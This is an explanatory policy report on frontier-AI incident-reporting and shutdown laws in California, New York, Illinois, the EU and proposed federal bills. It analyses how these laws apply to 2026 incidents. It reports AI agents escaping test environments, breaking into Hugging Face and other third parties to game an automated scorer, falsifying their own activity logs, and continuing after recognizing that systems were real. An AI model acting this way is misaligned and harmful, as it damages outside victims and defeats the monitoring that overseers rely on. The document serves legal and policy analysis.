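# Incident reporting and emergency shutdown rules for frontier AI, and the gaps in enforcing them

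## What the duties are, and the 2026 incidents that tested them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually define them by the computing power used to train them, and call the companies that train them frontier developers. Legislators in the United States and Europe have worked on two duties for these companies. Under a reporting duty, a developer must tell a public authority when something has gone seriously wrong with a model. Under a shutdown duty, it must be able to stop the model, and some proposals would also let the government order it to do so. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all written the reporting duty into law, but in the United States the power to order a shutdown has only been proposed in bills.

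One reason to require reporting is that AI companies understand their models better than governments do, a gap that Arnold and Llerena (2026) point to in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. A company may be reluctant to disclose an accident, and a legal duty requires it to. Arnold and Llerena also expect real incidents to resolve factual and political disputes and to prepare governments for the next event. Some reports are useful to third parties as well. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, for example, everyone else who runs that software needs a warning. Much of this also applies to near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

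Shutdown rules have the more immediate aim of cutting harm short while it is happening. Shutdown capability is the developer's technical ability to stop a model running, cut off its users, or both. An emergency order is a legal instruction from a government to the developer to restrict, suspend or shut down the model. A law can require the capability without giving any official the power to order its use. Neither the capability nor an order does much about an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot control the copies.

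The reporting and shutdown duties depend partly on each other. Officials cannot order a company to stop a model if they do not know it is misbehaving, and a report that arrives two weeks late may teach them a lot but will rarely help them stop anything.

### The laws, 2024 to 2026

California tried to impose both duties at once with SB 1047, a bill by state Senator Scott Wiener. It would have made frontier developers assess whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. It would also have required a kill switch and annual audits by outside firms, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Eight of the state's members of Congress called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical" in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. Newsom vetoed it in late September 2024, arguing that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public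 a false sense of security, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

A year later, on September 29, 2025, Newsom signed Wiener's narrower replacement, SB 53, which leaves out SB 1047's audits and kill switch. Large developers must now publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit severe risks. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) lists the other main parts: a channel for companies and the public to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), protection for whistleblowers, civil penalties that the attorney general can seek, and yearly recommended updates. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it,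 and KQED points out that these reports go to the state rather than the public.

New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores, became law in December 2025, and its duties begin on January 1, 2027. With SB 315, Illinois became the third state to enact such a law. Arnold and Llerena note that both laws define a critical safety incident exactly as California's 2025 law does.

The European Union's AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident". Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The obligations began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, in the middle of the disclosures this section describes.

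The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In July 2026, members of Congress introduced several bills on AI emergencies. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, remains a proposal. It would require a developer to report a "covered incident" and would allow the government to order a shutdown because of the same incident.

The 2026 incidents revived the dispute over Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the veto caused a delay of about two years. Newsom's office responds that he signed SB 53, which its drafters designed to be updated as threats change. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna do not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna would prefer federal regulation. It is unclear what an audit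 would have caught, and an annual audit is slow compared with the problem at OpenAI, which grew in two months from a stray message between agents to a break-in at another company.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps using software tools. OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and had switched off safeguards that its public products have. The agents left their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which no human had told them to do. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and played a smaller part. All of this was internal use, meaning a developer's own use or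 testing of a model.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report, and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents left messages for one another through an unapproved channel and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
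| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | OpenAI's incident responders |
| July 5–6 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server, and rebuilt it | OpenAI's security team; on July 6, the maker of the server's software |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations | OpenAI |
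| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, in the week of July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, without knowing whose model was behind it | The public and law enforcement |
| July 17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI did not yet know of its own part |
| July 19 | An alert led OpenAI to agents at work inside its own research network | OpenAI's security team |
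| July 20 | OpenAI compared evidence with Hugging Face and connected the break-in to its own agents | Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI published its first account | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI and a team of outside investigators published full reports | The public |

OpenAI therefore had at least three signals before its agents reached Hugging Face. The June 27 signal is the hardest to explain, because responders had already linked the alert to an ExploitGym run and to the agents' improvised message board, yet the staff on call advised that the run could continue. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

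OpenAI is the only source for that explanation. The outside investigators were two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying how the agents behaved, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Mission Local reports that they agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the failure. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for key records, with little success, and California's attorney general has announced an investigation. There is still no independent account of who inside the company knew what in May and June.

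Hugging Face caught the break-in with its own AI-assisted monitoring. It could describe the damage but not name the source, and on July 16 it did not know whether the attacker was using a hosted model with its protections bypassed or an open-weight model without any. Forlini (2026) emphasizes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the attack about a week after it happened. The July 19 alert concerned OpenAI's own network, and at first its staff saw no link to Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders made the connection when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. A victim can report a break-in, but usually only the developer's records can tie it to a particular model, which is a practical reason for putting the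 reporting duty on the developer.

Stopping the agents took longer than finding them, even though OpenAI controlled the machines and the model had no outside users. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began halting the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of research models. On July 29 they found one more saved version of the model, which had little traffic, and shut that down too.

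About 1,200 agents used the message board from July 7 to 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators. Forlini reports that the agents exchanged around 70,000 messages.

The known harm is smaller than those figures might suggest. OpenAI found that agents had run their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, taken production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials, and on July 16 it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. It found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that other people download. Such tampering could have spread the damage much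 further. The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a staging post. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. No one was physically injured, and in July Arnold and Llerena described the monetary harm as limited.

OpenAI's story changed as the investigation went on. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions and that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. The statement left out the observations of May and June. A week later, an update added that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The investigators' report in August revised the motive. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce an answer for any task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated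 scorer worked, so they could make cheating pass for a real solution. They also made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their own actions. A regulator with only a first report, even one filed two weeks after discovery, would probably have had the July version of events.

### The later disclosures

The Hugging Face incident was one of several. On July 20, a day before its main statement, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI said it had paused the model. KQED cautioned at the time that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had had no incidents.

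On July 23, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began searching the records of 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. It notified the organizations on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. By then it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the access.

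In the most serious of the three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to gain further access. An internal research model caused the third incident and stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real.

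Because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the tests, Anthropic wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. It therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That fairly describes how the incidents began, but it fits less well with what Opus 4.7 did, which was to continue in all four of its runs after recognizing that the system was real.

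The search also missed a batch of transcripts, and a wider scan found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Mission Local reports that Meta has since disclosed unauthorized access by its own AI systems.

More OpenAI cases emerged in September, and outsiders found some of them first. Early that month, researchers described an attack by AI agents on disused wikis, and OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. Reuters also linked the company to a May incident that OpenAI had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website.

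Another incident involved RubyGems, the public repository from which Ruby programmers download code packages. On May 12, a member of its security team announced a "major malicious attack" and a halt to new sign-ups. Four months later, three of the researchers behind the wiki report concluded that OpenAI agents were very likely responsible. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) sets out their evidence: many of the packages had "oai" in their name or author details, the code looked machine-written, and the agents went after the same kind of files as the wiki agents, with similar tricks. Willison finds the similarity to the wiki agents the most persuasive. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents uploaded about 2,000 packages and tried to steal access keys, and that OpenAI said the tasks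 it had set were benign. It is unclear whether the agents obtained any keys. OpenAI was still investigating on September 15, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

The researchers also maintain that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible. If so, Willison thinks OpenAI either still could not find the attack in its own logs two months after Hugging Face, or had found it and kept quiet. The public evidence does not settle which. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would apply to a company that knew and kept quiet, but would never start for one that had not looked properly.

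In the Australian case, OpenAI found an incident but was slow to report it. On June 18, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's Medicare health scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicines, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). It did not reach any individual's medical records, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). In all, an OpenAI model reached four Australian government systems that month.

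Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) pieces together the sequence from press reports and OpenAI's statement. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face breach. It emailed Services Australia on September 10, about four weeks after the discovery and 84 days after the event, sending five paragraphs to a public inbox. Staff read the email the next day. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity and intelligence agency, on September 15, and first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breaches public later that week.

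Both sides contributed to the delay, although OpenAI's share was much larger. The company said it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologized on September 29. It later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

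## Which companies and models the rules cover

Frontier AI laws usually define the companies and models they cover by a combination of the computing power used to train a model, the company's revenue and some condition about who can use the model. Each law sets these criteria differently, so a company could have to report an incident under EU law but not under California law.

The table compares two laws in force with two bills before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would set national reporting rules. California's figures come from the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The EU's compute threshold comes from a bill analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The rest come from the two bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI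 Kill Switch Act* (2026) and *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Law or bill | Computing power | Money | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | More than 10^26 training operations | No minimum for incident reports; over $500 million in yearly revenue for the heavier duties | No condition for incident reports |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 training operations | No minimum | On the EU market, though lawyers dispute how strictly |
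| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Over $100 million of computing at US cloud prices | At least $500 million in yearly revenue "from such technology" | Open to third parties through an interface, hosted service or similar |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 training operations | No minimum for incident reports; over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years for the heavier duties | Available or in use in interstate or foreign commerce |

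### Computing power

An operation is a single arithmetic step, and 10^26 of them is 100 million billion billion. The figure is the total number of operations used in training, not the number per second. SB 53 counts operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25.

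The model must also be general-purpose. SB 53 covers only "foundation models", which learn from broad data, produce general output and adapt to many tasks. A model built only to design proteins would fall outside the law at any size. Newsom warned in his veto message on SB 1047 that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". His objection also applies to SB 53, which he signed, because it kept the vetoed bill's 10^26 threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 covered some models below the threshold, but legislators removed them to address opponents' concerns. Legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

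The more immediate problem is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a new model below the threshold can match an older one above it. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's limited scope but warns that a fixed threshold can become a less accurate proxy for capability over time. SB 53 also does not mention the computing used for a large model whose outputs a developer uses to train a smaller one. It encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models below the threshold.

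Regulators have different powers to correct for this. Under the AI Act, they can consider evidence besides computing power, including test results, the size of the training data and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert them to a model that falls outside the numerical thresholds. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the law's scope by regulation, but a late amendment removed that power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year, starting by January 1, 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. Officials would have to take account of gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower a threshold.

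The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars, so the amount of computing needed to reach it depends on the price of computing. If an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, does 400 trillion useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 4 × 10^25 operations at a rent of $3.40 an hour, or about 7 × 10^25 at $2 an hour. Both figures fall between the European and Californian thresholds. The Secretary of Homeland Security would determine the market price and would have to update the definitions every year, which makes the bill adaptable but leaves a developer near the threshold unsure whether it is covered.

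### Revenue, and the duties that come with it

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report critical safety incidents, publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. A developer counts as large, and has additional duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue from all sources in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and send Cal OES regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use.

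According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the two tiers are meant to put the stricter obligations on companies with more resources. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, again to address opposition. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the attorney general cannot seek them against a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident, even though the law requires it to report.

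Revenue is a poor guide to what a young AI company can build. SB 53 would treat a laboratory that raised billions from investors and spent them on training as a small developer if it sold nothing. The FRONTIER Act tries to address this by counting spending, but its "large" tier also requires more than $50 million in revenue over three years, so a laboratory with no sales would still have only the basic duties. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, those duties include reporting incidents to the Commerce Department and apply to frontier developers of any size.

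The same laboratory would be outside the AI Kill Switch Act, which covers only companies that make the technology available to third parties. The bill also exempts those that offer it solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Its revenue test is narrower than California's, because the $500 million has to come from the technology itself. This test is simple to apply to a company that sells access to a model. It is much harder to apply to an accounting program with an AI assistant, or to an advertising business that uses its own model to choose which ads people see, and the bill has no rule for dividing up the revenue.

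A company that qualifies through its commercial products probably could not exclude its unreleased models from the rules, because the bill defines the technology by what the model cost to develop and does not require that the public can use it.

### Open-weight models and foreign developers

Under SB 53, publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, so the developer must publish a transparency report. The developer must also report incidents involving its frontier models, and the law makes no exception for copies that other people run, though the developer may never hear about those incidents. The people running the copies have no duty of their own, because SB 53 defines frontier developers by how much computing power they have used to train a model. Someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computing power does not become a frontier developer.

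The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that operate a model, whether or not they trained it. A cloud company that earned enough from hosting someone else's open-weight model could have to maintain a shutdown capability for it. The original developer might not be covered if it only posted the weights for download, because that is arguably neither a hosted service nor anything similar. Officials must consider how developers release weights when updating the bill's definitions, so they could close that gap.

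None of these texts exempts developers based abroad. SB 53 does not mention where a developer is based. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that commercialize their AI in the EU (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026), and those companies must appoint a representative there. "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach," Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web. But if a foreign developer has no office, customers or assets in California and only publishes its weights online, the state has little to act against to enforce SB 53.

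### Models that are not on the EU market

The AI Act looks like the broadest of these laws because it has a low compute threshold and no revenue test, but its coverage of unreleased models is weak. A legal commentary in Chinese, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), traces this weakness to three definitions. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market under its own name. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Together, these definitions suggest that the duty to report serious incidents begins only at release.

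That reading would exclude much of what went wrong in 2026, because many of the escapes happened during testing. The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts such testing out of the office's reach.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues instead that companies cannot assume a model they keep in-house is out of scope. Recital 97 in the Act's preamble gives this view some support, because it excludes models in purely internal use only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that a company uses to build or run its commercial products might not qualify for this exclusion. However, recitals guide interpretation and do not create duties by themselves.

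OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but this did not settle the question, because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercial. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), from the research organization Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes Sol as the more natural basis for the report. OpenAI released Sol on July 9, two days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. Once Sol had brought the incident within the Act, a report would also have had to cover the research model, because the Act requires "relevant information" about the incident.

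This argument applies only if a released model was involved. In one of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, an internal research model acted alone. On the narrow reading, the AI Act would not have required a report of that incident, however much harm it did. LawAI also mentions a middle position, under which a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of development, but enforcement begins only at launch. That would cover most commercial models during testing, but not a model that the developer never meant to release, such as the main one involved at Hugging Face.

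### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a company in Texas trains a general-purpose model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sells it in the United States and Europe. It has never trained a larger one. Last year it had $2 billion in revenue, with $300 million from selling access to the model, $900 million from office software that includes the model as one feature, and the rest from products without AI. An agent running on the model then causes an incident serious enough to count under every law.

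California requires no report because the model is below 10^26 operations, so the company is not a frontier developer, even with $2 billion in revenue. In Europe, the model is on the market and is at six times the compute threshold, so the company must report to the AI Office unless it has persuaded the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

It is unclear whether the AI Kill Switch Act would cover the company. On the same assumptions about the H100, training took about 42 million chip-hours. That costs around $142 million at $3.40 an hour, which is above the bill's threshold, but only $83 million at $2, which is below it. Revenue is just as uncertain. Sales of access alone bring in $300 million, too little to qualify, while adding all the office software brings the total to $1.2 billion. The company would be covered only if the hourly price were high enough and enough of the office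 software revenue counted.

If the company then trains a successor with twice as much computing and keeps it for internal use, California's rules cover the new model, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the company becomes a large frontier developer with the full set of duties. Those duties begin when training starts, because SB 53 includes developers that intend to cross the threshold. In Europe, it is disputed whether the rules cover the new model while it remains unreleased. The company's status under the AI Kill Switch Act still depends on last year's revenue from the older model, although the new one would cost more than $100 million even at the lower price.

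### Whether the duty should follow the developer

The case for thresholds is that they spare small firms and let companies know in advance whether the rules cover them. A developer can estimate how much computation it will use before training begins, but not what abilities the model will have. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to value this early certainty, simplicity, and whether outsiders can check the result when it recommends new definitions. Reason Foundation credits the current thresholds with giving the law a clear and narrow scope.

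Outsiders are much less certain than developers about which models the rules cover. LawAI notes that public data do not show whether the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach exceeded 10^26 operations. If it did not, SB 53 would not have required OpenAI, one of the companies the law was most obviously meant to cover, to report an incident caused by that model alone, even if people had died.

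LawAI therefore proposes keeping the threshold for defining frontier developers but dropping it for deciding which incidents count. Once a company had met the threshold, it would report qualifying incidents involving any of its foundation models, whether released, internal or still in training. The proposal is one of several that LawAI made after Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the reporting rules.

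The duty would put little burden on small firms, since it would apply only to companies that have already started a training run of more than 10^26 operations. Those companies would have to monitor more models, including minor research ones, and that has a cost. But the breach of Hugging Face shows why a regulator would want to hear about research models. The proposal would not cover a company that has never crossed the threshold. The Texas company would still have no obligations to California for its first model, and there may be more companies like it as training becomes more efficient.

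### How federal rules could replace state ones

Congress could make California's definitions irrelevant through preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined federal rules for frontier models with a three-year limit on state regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper thought this limit could displace the frontier laws of all three states.

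The FRONTIER Act followed in July, and its preemption clause has no end date. States could not "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still apply general laws, protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing laws. The sponsors' intention is clearer, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause is aimed at. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it.

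State attorneys general could still take part in enforcement by opting in to receive reports and seek penalties. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is also broader than California's in some respects, so preemption would not necessarily mean fewer reports. Timing is a bigger worry. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, objects that state laws would lose force immediately, while the bill's private audit market would take years to build. Large developers would also have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks, which California already requires. States could no longer correct the reporting rules themselves, as California is now trying to do. The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

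To avoid duplicate rules, SB 53 lets Cal OES accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting requirements. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent and aim to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that tells Cal OES it will follow the federal standard complies with California's reporting rules by meeting that standard, and breaks California law if it fails to. Cal OES must withdraw its acceptance if the federal standard stops being equivalent. In his signing message, quoted by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025), Newsom encouraged the legislature to align the state's rules with any federal standards that were at least as protective.

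Unlike preemption, this arrangement lets California decide whether the federal rules are good enough. It covers only incident reporting, so the duty to publish a safety framework would remain. The state could still know less, because an acceptable federal standard does not have to require reports to California. A developer could comply by reporting only to a federal agency, and Cal OES would then depend on that agency to pass the information on.

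## Which events must be reported under US state laws

SB 53 requires the companies it covers to report any "critical safety incident" involving one of their frontier models. The law's text, as AGORA reproduces it, defines four categories of incident, three of which apply only after someone has suffered harm. The category for models that deceive their developers does not require harm, so the dispute over whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach is mostly about that category.

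| Category in SB 53 | Harm required | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or altering or taking them | Death or bodily injury | No known theft of a frontier model's weights, and no injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Damage far below the threshold |
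| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Probably a loss of control, but no injury |
| A frontier model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | None, but the behavior must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed |

### The categories that require harm

Anyone who copies a model's weights, its trained parameters, can run it without the developer's safeguards. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft to Cal OES until it led to an injury or death. That might take months, and the developer would then have to trace the injury back to the stolen copy. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary of the law, late amendments to the bill added the words "death or bodily injury" for both stolen weights and loss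 of control.

SB 53 does not define loss of control or set a minimum severity for the injury. If an agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed a company's records, causing $900 million in damage but hurting no one, none of the three harm-based categories would apply. The developer would have to report the incident if the same agent had instead taken over a warehouse robot and broken one worker's finger.

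The $900 million case does not qualify because the category for catastrophic harm starts at $1 billion. A catastrophic risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. All the damage must come from a single incident, so losses from several smaller break-ins cannot be combined to reach the threshold. Damage to intangible property counts, but a fall in share prices does not, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill. The risk must also have been "foreseeable", which leaves some room to argue that a disaster nobody had imagined does not count.

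These conditions fit poorly with the reasons legislators gave for the duty. They wrote in the law's findings that timely reports would let the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public". A developer that waits for an injury before reporting cannot give early warning. Even the law's faster deadline for imminent danger applies only to an event that already meets the definition. As Arnold and Llerena point out, if only mass deaths or enormous damage trigger a report, the government will usually have heard about the event already.

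### Deceiving the developer

The deception category covers a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A developer has to report the deception only if it occurs outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased.

SB 53 does not define "deceptive technique." The model must deceive its developer, so tricking a stranger into giving up a password does not qualify. A model can also break out of a test environment without deceiving anyone, by exploiting a software flaw. In July, the public did not know whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena wrote that month that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task.

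The evidence published in August makes deception much easier to show. Mission Local reports that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A developer relies on logs to see what its agents have done, so faking them is a deceptive technique under almost any definition. It is still unclear whether the words "to subvert" refer to the model's purpose. If they do, the developer needs evidence of what the model was trying to do, and Arnold and Llerena warn that deception is especially hard to define when it depends on an AI agent's intentions.

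#### The exclusion for evaluations

SB 53 has no general exception for evaluations. Its exclusion appears only in the deception category and covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which refers back to deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. This wording supports Arnold and Llerena's view that the exclusion arguably does not apply to the evaluation OpenAI was running. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" that kind of evaluation, but it left out the deception category when it described the law as covering only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm.

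OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack, not whether they would falsify its logs. The agents' task was to defeat the barriers in the exercises, while the logs and network controls belonged to OpenAI. This weakens any argument OpenAI could make that a hacking test with the safeguards switched off invites a model to get around every barrier it meets.

Other parts of the law suggest that legislators expected reports about unreleased models. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's "development" and "use" of a model, and Cal OES must provide a way for developers to state whether an incident involved internal use.

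KQED describes another case that comes closer to falling under the exclusion. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped an isolated system and sent a message back, as a researcher had challenged it to do. It then went beyond the challenge and found a way onto the wider internet. If the model had deceived Anthropic to escape, the exclusion would plausibly cover the escape the researcher had asked for, but it is less clear that it would cover the additional steps.

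#### "Materially increased catastrophic risk"

This condition is the hardest to apply, and Arnold and Llerena think it is also the hardest for the Hugging Face breach to meet. They argue that most improvements in AI capability raise the potential consequences of an agent's actions. They also consider the breach, which had limited costs and caused no injuries, far removed from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute.

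The small amount of harm should not decide whether the breach qualifies. The deception category has no harm requirement, and it would add almost nothing to the law if it covered only nearly catastrophic incidents. The breach also involved two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Before July, a developer could have treated that combination as mostly theoretical.

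A stronger argument against reporting is that SB 53 requires the manner of the deception to demonstrate the increased risk, and the agents falsified their logs to get a better score on a test. A case for reporting has to explain how that makes a billion-dollar loss materially more likely. One explanation is that developers rely on monitoring to stop an agent before it does serious damage, and an agent willing to falsify logs for a test score might do so when more is at stake. This is reasonable, but it is a judgment about future models as much as about the incident. SB 53 also does not specify the baseline for the increase, which could be the risk from earlier models or the risk the developer had estimated for this one.

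Based on the August evidence, the agents probably used deceptive techniques and the exclusion does not apply, but it is unclear whether the condition about risk is met. This assumes that the model responsible was trained with enough computation to count as a frontier model. Arnold and Llerena object that developers often cannot tell whether an event shows deception or increased risk until they have investigated it, and producing that information is the purpose of a report. The developer also makes the first judgment alone, and if it decides that the event does not qualify, Cal OES may never learn about it.

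### How California officials applied the test

At a state legislative hearing on the breach on August 10, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their full reports. His answer was reasonable given OpenAI's July description of the events, but the later evidence of falsified logs is directly relevant to the one reporting category that could have applied.

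In December, the office of California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, still considered it unclear whether developers had to report any of the year's incidents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. Wiener believes that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach.

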